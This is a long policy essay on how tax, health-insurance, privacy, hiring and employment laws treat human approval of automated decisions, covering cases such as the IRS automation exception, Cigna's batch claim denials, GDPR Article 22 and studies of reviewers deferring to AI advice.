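The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of H.R. 5346* (2025) describes two exceptions. The statute exempts some penalties by name, mainly those for filing late, paying late and paying too little estimated tax. It also exempts any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means", a phrase Congress did not define.

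### The Walquist case

Craig and Maria Walquist's tax return for 2014 claimed an $87,648 "Remand for Lawful Money Reduction", which does not exist in tax law, and left out $1,215 in unemployment benefits. An IRS program sent them a letter proposing $13,832 in extra tax and a 20% penalty of $2,766.40, according to a case summary by the legal research service midpage. When they didn't reply, the program sent a notice of deficiency without any examiner having looked at the penalty. A notice of deficiency is a formal demand that a taxpayer can challenge in the Tax Court before paying.

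The Tax Court held in February 2019 that the penalty needed no approval, because a program had calculated it "without the involvement of a human IRS examiner". The Walquists had hardly contested this. They failed to appear at trial, and the court fined them $12,500 for frivolous arguments. But the ruling is hard to fault as a reading of the statute. Even without the exception, it would be unclear who had to approve the penalty, since a program is not an "individual" and has no immediate supervisor.

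Sixteen days later the court applied the exception to a company that had filed its return almost six months late. The penalty was $195 a month for each of its two shareholders, or $2,340. In *ATL & Sons Holdings, Inc. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, Gustafson (2019) explained that anyone who knows the dates and the number of shareholders will get the same figure. The company seemed to argue that the penalty could not be automatic because the law excuses lateness for "reasonable cause". Judge Gustafson answered that the taxpayer has to raise that excuse, and that most of the penalties Congress exempted by name allow a similar one.

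A program of this kind also cannot offer to drop a late-filing penalty in return for a concession, so little is lost when penalties based on simple arithmetic need no approval. However, the Senate report also states that penalties should be "imposed where appropriate", and a program can impose an inappropriate one when the penalty depends on more than dates and amounts.

### The rule in force since December 2024

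A Treasury regulation, *Supervisory and higher level official approval for penalties* (2024), now defines the exception for penalties the IRS assesses on or after 23 December 2024. A penalty is automatic if an IRS program generates the notice that proposes it. It stops being automatic if the taxpayer challenges the penalty, or the tax behind it, and an IRS employee considers the challenge before the IRS assesses the penalty or issues a notice of deficiency. A supervisor must then approve the penalty.

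Under the regulation, whether a supervisor must approve a penalty can depend on what the taxpayer writes. In one of the regulation's examples, the IRS's Automated Underreporter program, which compares tax returns with what banks, employers and others have reported, finds income missing from a return. It mails a notice proposing more tax and a penalty, with 30 days to respond. The taxpayer writes back asking only for more time. The IRS allows it, hears nothing more, and the program issues a notice of deficiency. The taxpayer has replied but has not challenged anything, so the penalty is still automatic and nobody has to approve it. If the letter had explained that the income belonged to someone else, and an employee had considered that explanation, a supervisor would have had to approve the penalty.

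Making approval depend on a challenge makes some sense, because the taxpayer often knows facts that the IRS does not. But the regulation requires approval only if "an IRS employee" also considers the challenge. If an AI agent reads the taxpayer's explanation, compares it with the bank's records, rejects it and issues the notice, no employee has considered the challenge. On a literal reading, the penalty remains automatic even though the taxpayer disputed it. A court might reject that reading, since it would also let the IRS avoid the approval requirement by leaving letters unopened. The regulation's only example of an automatic penalty involves a program that matches figures and sends standard notices, and it gives no guidance on software that can evaluate a reply.

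Where approval is necessary, any writing that shows the supervisor's assent is enough under the regulation. In one example, a supervisor's signature on a cover memorandum sending the case to the IRS's appeals office counts as approval. In another, the taxpayer agrees to a penalty and signs the examiner's report before the supervisor has approved the penalty, and the later approval is valid if it comes before assessment. An examiner could therefore pressure a taxpayer with an unapproved penalty and get the supervisor's approval after the taxpayer gave in, which is close to what Congress wanted to stop in 1998.

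### Penalties that depend on a state of mind

The IRS penalized Piper Trucking & Leasing, an Ohio company, for failing to file its employees' wage statements for 2015. Parker Tax Publishing's *No Supervisory Approval Needed for Assessment of Penalties Under Sec. 6721(e)* (2023) describes the procedure. The Social Security Administration sends two warning letters to an employer that has not filed. If the employer answers neither, its name goes into a database that the IRS receives each year. An IRS program then sends a letter asserting a penalty for "intentional disregard" of the filing duty, and assesses the penalty if the employer doesn't answer that letter either.

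In 2023 the Tax Court held that this penalty was automatic and needed no approval. The IRS could therefore penalise a company for deliberately ignoring the law even if no one at the agency had concluded that it did so. An employer that ignores three letters is probably disregarding its duty, and a human examiner would usually infer the same. That inference does not hold if the letters went to an old address, but the court did not have to consider this because Piper had not disputed its liability at its IRS hearing.

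Automated findings of negligence are more controversial. Gustafson expressly left open whether they count as automatic, but the regulation makes no exception for them. Their strongest critic is the National Taxpayer Advocate, who leads an independent office inside the IRS that helps taxpayers. The tax code defines negligence to include failing to make "a reasonable attempt" to comply with the law. The Advocate's *Legislative Recommendation #34* argues that judging whether an attempt was reasonable means looking at what the taxpayer did and why.

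The IRS relies on a Treasury rule that treats leaving out income that somebody else has reported as a strong sign of negligence. It has programmed the Underreporter system to propose a negligence penalty when income appears to be missing for a second year in a row. In 2007 its lawyers advised that such a penalty was appropriate "in the absence of any other evidence" that the omission was not negligent. The Advocate objects that the system doesn't look for such evidence. It cannot tell whether a bank that reported the income sent its form to the wrong address or made a mistake on it. A taxpayer's failure to answer the notice doesn't prove much either, because the taxpayer may have moved, put the notice aside, or accepted the extra tax without realising that avoiding the penalty required a reply.

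The Taxpayer Advocate Service calls negligence penalties "inherently subjective" and says a computer cannot judge them. That claim is weaker now that an AI agent could write to the taxpayer, check the address and ask the bank to confirm the figure. But the Service's main complaint is about a system that does none of these things, so it still holds even if a better system could do them. The National Taxpayers Union (NTU), a group that campaigns for lower taxes, made a similar objection while the regulation was still a proposal, complaining that under the automation exception "the taxpayer is the first human to see the penalty".

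The Advocate wants Congress to amend the exception so that it does not cover negligence. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *2026 Purple Book* (2025), an annual list of proposed changes to the law, repeats the recommendation. Under the change, an employee would have to find negligence in each case, and a supervisor would have to agree. Each penalty would take more staff time, and the IRS would probably impose fewer.

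Treasury proposed the opposite in its revenue plans for fiscal years 2024 and 2025. The proposal would have removed the approval requirement for all penalties in section 6662 of the tax code, including those for negligence and for substantially understating tax. One reason a tax administration might want this is to avoid litigation over approvals. In a 2021 case that the Joint Committee on Taxation cites, the IRS lost a fraud penalty because the supervisor approved it two days after the taxpayer received the examiner's report. But removing the requirement would end supervisors' review of penalties that human examiners propose, where the risk of penalties being used to bargain is greatest.

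### How many penalties the exception affects

The IRS imposed 38.2 million penalties in fiscal 2023 related to the income tax of individuals, estates and trusts. The Advocate's breakdown shows that not all of them escaped approval because a computer calculated them.

| Penalty | Number in fiscal 2023 | Exempt from approval by name |
|---|---|---|
| Paying late | 18.6 million | Yes |
| Paying too little estimated tax | 14.2 million | Yes |
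| Filing late | 3.3 million | Yes |
| Bounced cheques | 1.5 million | No |
| All others | About 0.6 million | Mostly no |

The first three kinds make up 36.1 million penalties, or about 94% of the total, and would need no approval even if Congress repealed the automation exception. The exception can therefore account for at most about 2.1 million penalties, most of them for bounced cheques, which involve little judgment. The last 0.6 million include negligence penalties and penalties that supervisors did approve. These figures don't show how many findings of negligence are automated, so the case against automating them rests on how the IRS reaches them.

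### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent dispute has been about when a supervisor must approve a penalty. On 31 December 2015 an IRS agent wrote to the lawyer for Bernard Swift, a Texas doctor, recommending a 20% penalty. The supervisor signed the approval form four days later. Swift argued that this was too late because approval should come before the agent tells the taxpayer about a penalty. Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026) answered for the government in *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* that the statute's only deadline is that approval must come before the penalty is assessed. They added that agents who know a supervisor will check a penalty later have less reason to propose a bad one.

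The Supreme Court declined to hear Swift's case on 20 April 2026 (*Supreme Court Passes on Case Challenging IRS Penalty Approval*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). A week later it declined to hear another couple's challenge to a $345,000 penalty (Lucero, *Justices Won't Hear Couple's IRS Penalty Approval Fight*, 2026). In October 2025, the IRS had deleted a staff manual instruction, in place since 2021, for agents to get approval before sending a taxpayer a written offer to agree to a penalty.

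Congress has been moving the other way. On 1 December 2025 the House passed the FAIR Act (Leddy, *House Passes Two Taxpayer Protection Bills*). The bill (U.S. Congress, *Fair and Accountable IRS Reviews Act*) would require approval before the IRS sends any written communication about a penalty. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024) had asked for this so that approval would not become "an after-the-fact rubber stamp". But the bill changes only the general rule and leaves the automation exception unchanged.

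A larger bill would narrow the exception slightly. Under the Senate Finance Committee's *Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act*, as published in February 2026, approval would have to come no later than the first notice that the taxpayer can appeal. The exception would no longer apply when the IRS bans people from claiming certain tax credits, such as the one for low-paid workers, after finding that they claimed the credit fraudulently or with reckless or intentional disregard of the rules. A supervisor would therefore have to approve a finding that a parent was reckless about a tax credit, but the IRS could still use a program to find the same parent negligent about bank interest without a supervisor's approval. One possible reason for the difference is that a ban lasts at least two years and can cost a poor family far more than a penalty.

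The Senate passed a version of the Act without objection on 30 September 2026 (Erb, 2026, *IRS Reform Bill Clears Senate Without Objection, Waits For House*). The House had not yet agreed to it in November, when business groups urged it to do so (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026, *Coalition in Support of the TAS Act*). *Imagine a New Taxpayer Experience* (Jennings, 2026) described the reform as still under way on 4 December. The bill expires if the two chambers don't agree on a text before this Congress ends in January.

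The Advocate supports some automation. In July 2026 the IRS began automatically granting some penalty relief that taxpayers previously had to request. Current Federal Tax Developments' *The National Taxpayer Advocate's Perspective* reports that the Advocate called this "a major taxpayer win", partly because relief would no longer depend on getting through to the IRS by phone.

### Doctors who approved denials in batches

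A supervisor or doctor can also approve a case without examining it, which is nominal review. Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong described an example at the health insurer Cigna in a March 2023 ProPublica article, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Cigna's PXDX system compared the code for each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which the company would pay. If the two didn't match, it sent the claim to a company doctor, who could sign off on a batch of denials without opening the patients' files.

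Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "We literally click and submit." One doctor denied about 121,000 of the claims.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and disputed that its doctors denied claims without examining them. It said that it had created the system to speed up payment for routine tests, and that claims with the right codes went through automatically. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of them. The company later said that the system used simple sorting and no artificial intelligence.

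Some of this is persuasive, since a mismatched code may be only a billing mistake, and spotting one doesn't take a medical degree. But Cigna was denying these claims as medically unnecessary, which is a judgment about the patient. Its other point, that the patient had already had the test, doesn't help someone who must now pay for it.

The Cigna patients were in one way worse informed than the Walquists. The IRS openly relied on the fact that no examiner had looked at the Walquists' penalty, but a doctor's name on a denial suggests that a doctor considered the case. A patient who believes this may see little point in appealing. In a 2014 internal document, Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal if it added a particular test to the system.

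### State laws that require a clinician to decide

For more than 20 years, California law had allowed only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. A doctor who clicked through a batch of denials could satisfy the part of the rule about who decided.

The state's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, adds that software may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. The professional who decides must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Regulators can inspect the software.

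Other states followed with different wording. Since September 2025, Texas has barred insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly". Maryland's law, in force since October 2025, prohibits AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care. In Nebraska, from January 2026, AI may not be the sole basis for a denial on grounds of medical necessity. Nebraska's wording is the easiest to satisfy with nominal review, because an insurer can argue that the doctor's click to approve the denial was a second basis.

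Arizona's law comes closest to addressing what happened at Cigna. Since July 2026 an insurer's medical director has had to review each such denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Approving a batch of 50 denials in ten seconds would plainly break this rule, whether or not the sorting software counted as AI. To prove a violation, a regulator would need records of how long the doctor spent and which files the doctor opened. ProPublica had such figures only because it obtained internal documents.

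These laws also leave out many patients. About two-thirds of Americans with job-based health insurance are in plans that the employer funds itself, and federal law largely prevents states from regulating those plans. Federal law also overrides most state rules for private Medicare plans, although federal regulations require a doctor or other suitable professional to review those plans' denials based on medical necessity. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but the order did not repeal any of them. A rule like Arizona's would be harder to challenge as an AI law, since it regulates what an insurer's doctor must do.

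Patients in employer plans may do better by relying on the plan's own wording. The plans in a California lawsuit against Cigna promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed, concluding that if the patients' allegations were true, letting an algorithm make the decision conflicted with the plain language of the plans. The ruling was preliminary, but the judge read the plans as requiring a doctor to make the decision, not just sign it.

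### When the wrong person approves

Courts can be strict when the law names who must approve something. Under a 1968 US statute, federal investigators could apply to a judge for a wiretap only with authorisation from the attorney general or an assistant attorney general specially designated by the attorney general. In 1970 investigators tapped the phone of Dominic Giordano, a suspected drug dealer in Baltimore. Their application named Assistant Attorney General Will Wilson as the authorising official, but Wilson had not reviewed it. Attorney General John Mitchell's executive assistant had approved it and put Mitchell's initials on a memorandum.

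In *United States v. Giordano* (1974), the Supreme Court held that the executive assistant had no power to approve the application and that prosecutors could not use the wiretap evidence, even though a judge had also approved the wiretap. Congress had wanted "the mature judgment of a particular, responsible Department of Justice official" before any application reached a judge. If an AI agent had approved the application in Mitchell's name, the Court would almost certainly have reached the same result.

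In *United States v. Chavez*, a companion case decided the same day, the papers again wrongly named Wilson, but this time Mitchell had personally approved the application, so the Court allowed the evidence. The misleading paperwork mattered less than whether an authorised official had made the decision.

Neither decision depended on how carefully the official had read the file. *Giordano* protects a suspect from approval by the wrong person, but it offers little help if an authorised official approves a stack of applications at the speed of Cigna's doctors. Congress has since allowed more officials, including deputy assistant attorneys general, to authorise a wiretap. Spreading the work gives each official more time to read an application, but the statute doesn't set a minimum reading time.

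## Laws that apply only when no person is involved

The wiretap statute and the tax penalty rule require a person to approve something. Some other laws, such as section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, protect people from automated decisions and stop applying once a person takes part.

Suppose the town with the clearance rule adopts a second rule, which lets tenants demand a hearing if a program alone has ordered their home cleared. The program proposes 36 orders in a year. If the department sends them out without involving an officer, all 36 households can demand a hearing. If an officer first opens the list and clicks "approve all" without reading any of the orders, none of the households can.

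### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The best-known law of this kind is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a welfare benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's example of a similarly significant effect is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour solely by automated processing.

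Article 22 allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

All of this applies only if the decision was "solely" automated. Europe's data protection authorities wrote in their 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". On that reading, the decision would still count as solely automated despite the town officer's click. But the word "meaningful" does not appear in Article 22, so a company can still argue that any human step takes a decision outside the article.

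The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related argument in December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender refused the loan. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, because the lender decides whom to lend to. Under that argument, Article 22 would have covered neither company if the lender had pointed to an employee who signed the refusal.

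The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It was concerned that any other reading would leave a gap in protection, since the lender usually can't explain a score that another company calculated. Because the test depends on how much the score influences the result, a lender can't avoid it just by having a person sign the decision. But the German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, and the Court didn't say whether a lender that accepts a third of low-scoring applicants also "draws strongly" on the score.

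Breaking Article 22 can lead to large fines. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million after complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that worked on the case, attributes the finding to "the complete absence of human intervention".

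Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent removals (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate, because it had removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The appeal may depend partly on whether a person reviewed those cases, and how closely. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the same issue in 2023, in a separate case about drivers whom Uber accused of fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the removals, but the court was not satisfied that their role was more than symbolic, and it treated the decisions as automated.

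### Proposed changes in the EU

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. The new wording would list the conditions under which companies may make solely automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The national governments negotiating in the Council seem to have agreed. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a Council text that dropped the change, and a second compromise text in April kept the prohibition.

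The April text would still make one exception easier to use. Under the current wording, a customer can argue that automation is not "necessary" for a contract if an employee could have made the same decision. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains that a decision could count as necessary even if automation was not the only way to make it. A bank with plenty of loan officers could then automate its refusals under the contract exception, though it would still have to provide human intervention if applicants asked for it.

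EU member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament come next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The 2016 wording remains in force for now. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the April compromise removed the word "solely".

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

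Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but replaced it on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. EU law leaves this test mostly to guidelines. The Act also loosened the restrictions, so organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell people about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter rule now applies mainly to sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

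The Act does not define "meaningful", but in March the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on what it means. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should understand the system's limits, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. This applies to every case, so if a company checks one decision in 20, the other 19 are still solely automated. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement. The ICO's example of real involvement is a personnel manager who looks at the records from a clocking-in system before deciding to warn an employee about lateness.

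The draft also contains a possible loophole, because a program that merely applies a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, does not count as making a decision. A delivery company could argue that removing every driver rated below 4.5 stars is such a rule. If that argument succeeded, the safeguards would not apply, even though nobody had reviewed the driver's case. The ICO would probably reply that a rating, unlike a card type, evaluates a person. The final guidance should make this distinction explicit, because many harmful systems consist of a score and a cut-off.

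The Act also lets ministers make regulations, with Parliament's approval, stating that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A government that wanted faster decisions could use this power to count a person's quick confirmation as meaningful involvement.

Parliament chose a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being "an opportunity" to "accept, reject or influence the decision". Giving an analyst a reject button would probably keep a decision out of this category, even if the analyst never pressed it.

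In May the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations were implementing meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) described its guidance as still "forthcoming" on 13 November. The regulator has also asked companies for evidence about AI agents, including who is legally responsible for the personal data they use. The answers will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026).

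### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers a program only if its output carries enough weight in employment decisions. The program must "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" to count as an "automated employment decision tool". Employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

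The city's rules define this phrase narrowly, covering only employers that rely on the tool's score alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. An employer is covered if it counts the score for 40% of its decision and an interview and a written test for 30% each, but not if it counts all three equally, even though the score may still decide who gets the job. Only the employer knows what weights it used, and a recruiter can truthfully say that the interview mattered too.

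In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues studied the effect by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not use such a tool and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs because recruiters were involved. An outsider cannot tell these cases from violations, which is why the researchers called the result "null compliance".

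In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's consumer and worker protection department enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in two years, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. Weak enforcement therefore explains some of the employers' missing audits, and a wider trigger would not by itself have fixed that. But it would have made inspections easier, because an inspector would only have to establish that an employer used a score, not reconstruct how much a recruiter relied on it.

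### California's narrower trigger

The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules require businesses to notify people before using automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing or jobs. Businesses must also explain the technology on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out. These duties begin on 1 January 2027.

The agency's 2024 draft covered technology that "substantially" facilitated a human decision, meaning that the technology's output was "a key factor" in the decision. After objections from business groups and Governor Gavin Newsom, the agency removed this wording. The final rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. A lender whose loan officers consider a program's score among other evidence can avoid the final rules,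 although the draft would have covered it.

The agency counts a reviewer as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who accepts a ranking without reading the applications would fail this test, but someone would have to prove that the recruiter did not read them.

Another California regulator, the Civil Rights Council, made the opposite choice in its employment discrimination rules, in force since October 2025. They cover computer systems that make a decision or "facilitate" a human one, so a hiring program is still covered when a recruiter is involved. Employers must keep the related records for four years.

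### Clinical software that a doctor can check

Software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment to a health professional can be sold in the US without clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it qualifies for an exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, it must let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that the professional is not meant to rely mainly on them. Software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly doesn't qualify.

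The FDA read the exemption narrowly in 2022 and relaxed its position in January 2026. The earlier guidance generally required software to offer a list of options, because doctors might follow a single answer without thinking. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. The agency still considers software for urgent decisions outside the exemption, because the doctor would have no time to review its reasoning.

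The exemption makes sense if doctors who can see the software's reasoning will usually examine it. But the exemption depends on how the manufacturer designs and labels the product, and doesn't require any doctor to open the explanation. The software would keep its exemption even if a hospital scheduled only three minutes for each patient, leaving doctors as little chance to check the reasoning as in an emergency.

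### Australia's duty to disclose

Australia has avoided the word "solely" in a duty that begins on 10 December 2026. Government agencies and most larger businesses will have to describe certain uses of computer programs in their privacy policies. The duty applies if a program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one.

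The OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), an issues paper from the Australian information commissioner's office, illustrates this with a spreadsheet formula. If the formula scores callers to a domestic violence hotline, and the score is a key factor in the order in which staff respond, the organisation must disclose it. If the formula only calculates a caller's age from a date of birth, the organisation does not have to. California dropped the same phrase, "key factor".

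A person makes the final decision in both hotline examples, so that can't be the difference between them. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* advises that the duty may apply to AI-assisted processes "even where a person makes the final decision". The OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026), released in September, refers to programs that "make or inform" decisions.

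However, the duty only requires an organisation to state what kinds of personal information its programs use and what kinds of decisions they make or support. The organisation need not tell individuals that a program affected their case, and they gain no right to an explanation or a human review. Western Australia's privacy law has required that state's public bodies to provide notice and human intervention on request since July 2026. In *Automated Decision Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), the Law Council of Australia supports the federal duty but argues that privacy law has limits, and calls for a binding framework for government decisions.

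Privacy policies must list decisions made solely by a program separately from those in which a program plays a substantial part. An agency whose staff approve every recommendation without reading it could still put its decisions on the second list, and readers would assume that somebody had considered each case.

### Whether reviewers catch the machine's errors

These laws treat a human reviewer as a protection, which is justified only if reviewers notice mistakes. *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, tested this in hiring. In the study, 528 people chose candidates for 16 kinds of job, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, they chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the recommendations were severely biased towards one race, participants followed them about 90% of the time.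 The participants were online volunteers, not professional recruiters, which might explain some of their deference.

In an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2025, about 1,400 people who worked in personnel or banking in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. A reviewer sees one applicant at a time, but discrimination often becomes visible only when someone compares hundreds of results.

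Reviewers have a better chance of catching errors in medicine, because a doctor can check a diagnosis against the facts of a single case. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those given correct advice. They clearly rejected some of the bad advice, or their scores would have been far lower, but their training did not fully protect them.

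Explanations may help less than the clinical software exemption assumes. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure. On their own, the clinicians diagnosed 73% of cases correctly. Advice from a deliberately biased AI model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When they also saw which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model, the reduction was 9.1 points, but the difference could be due to chance. Software that reads X-rays isn't exempt, and a written explanation might work better than a highlighted image. Still, many clinicians followed the model even when the image showed that it had relied on the wrong part of the X-ray.

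The way an organisation sets up a review also affects how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check labels that an AI system had suggested. Some had to correct any label they marked as wrong, while others only had to mark it. Those who had to make corrections accepted more wrong labels, presumably because agreeing was less work. Agreeing with the SweetREX tool was reportedly also less work for US housing officials.

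Human review can sometimes improve decisions. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, but they tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI. A reviewer is therefore most useful when they know something the program doesn't, such as that a tenant has already made the repairs. As models improve, a reviewer who sees only the same file as the program will have this advantage in fewer tasks.

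Errors are probably more common in all of these experiments than in office work, because researchers plant many mistakes to measure how reviewers respond. A reviewer who meets one mistake in 200 cases has less reason to stay alert, though knowing that a real patient or applicant is affected may make them more careful.

### What a two-second approval changes

The table applies each law to an employee who accepts a program's answer in two seconds without opening the file. For the clinical exemption, the employee is a doctor.

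| Law | What takes a case outside the law | Effect of the two-second approval |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision is not "solely" automated | None, if a court follows the guidelines on token review |
| UK 2025 Act, general rule | Meaningful human involvement | None, unless ministers define it as meaningful |
| UK 2025 Act, intelligence services | An opportunity for a person to intervene | The protection probably lapses |
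| New York City, Local Law 144 | The score does not outweigh or overrule everything else | None, if the score was the main factor |
| California privacy rules | A reviewer who understands, analyses and can change the output | None |
| US clinical software exemption | A professional can review the basis of the advice | The software stays exempt, whether or not the doctor looks |
| Australian disclosure duty | The program plays no substantial part | None |

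On paper, most of these laws would still apply when a person only clicks to approve a program's decision, because their drafters or regulators considered more than whether a person was present. If presence is the only test, a batch approval like those at Cigna can satisfy a law that requires a person and avoid a law that applies only without one. Requiring "meaningful" involvement is better, but a tenant or job applicant cannot see how long the reviewer spent, and the experiments suggest that even a reviewer who reads the file will often accept the program's mistake.

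Australia's test avoids most of this problem because it depends on what the program contributed to the decision, which an organisation can't change by having a person sign off. The test may have been politically possible only because the duty it triggers is so light. California's regulator proposed almost the same trigger for a right to opt out, which would have cost businesses far more, but later dropped that trigger.

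## Employment laws that count workers and layoffs

Many US employment laws apply only to employers with a minimum number of employees, called a headcount threshold. Layoff-notice laws also apply only when enough people lose their jobs at one place within a short time. A firm that replaces workers with software has fewer employees to count toward the threshold, and if it replaces them slowly, it may never lay off enough people at once to have to give notice.

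### The main US thresholds

Legislators set minimum headcounts partly to spare small businesses. In a 1993 case, a federal appeals court inferred from the minimum in discrimination law that Congress wanted to protect "small entities with limited resources". The Texas Workforce Commission's *Thresholds for Coverage Under Employment-Related Laws* lists the four federal minimums in this table.

| Law | Minimum number of employees | What the law does | How to count |
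|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | 15 | Bans discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin | Every working day in at least 20 weeks of this year or last |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | 20 | Bans discrimination against people aged 40 or over | The same |
| Family and Medical Leave Act | 50 | Gives up to 12 weeks' unpaid leave for illness, a new child or a sick relative | At least 20 weeks of this year or last, and 50 employees within 75 miles when the worker asks for leave |
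| WARN Act | 100 | Requires 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff | On the day the notice is due, usually leaving out part-time staff |

Congress passed the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act in 1988. It also covers firms with 100 or more employees, including part-timers, who together work at least 4,000 hours a week. Disability discrimination law, like Title VII, applies to employers with 15 or more employees. The equal-pay law applies from the first employee, according to the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law.

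In *Walters v. Metropolitan Ed. Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer "has" an employee on any working day when the two are in an employment relationship, even if the employer isn't paying the employee for that day. The EEOC calls this the "payroll method". Suppose a shop has 13 full-time staff and two people who work only from Monday to Wednesday. Under the payroll method, the shop has 15 employees every day, enough for Title VII to apply. If only people paid for that day counted, the shop would have 13 on Thursdays and Fridays, and the law would not apply.

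Discrimination law still applies for a time after a firm shrinks, because the employee count also covers the previous year. If a firm has 15 employees from January and falls to 14 in August, it has already had 15 for more than 20 weeks that year, so Title VII applies to it until the end of the following year.

### A firm that shrinks from 120 employees to 14

Suppose a firm processes invoices for other companies and has 120 full-time employees in one building. It brings in AI agents and stops replacing people who leave. If a quarter of the staff leave each year, the firm will have 14 employees left after about seven and a half years. By then it processes twice as many invoices as it did at the start.

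The WARN Act stops applying to a firm as soon as its payroll falls to 99 employees. Federal law would not require the firm to give notice before dismissing 60 people the next day, although some states have lower thresholds.

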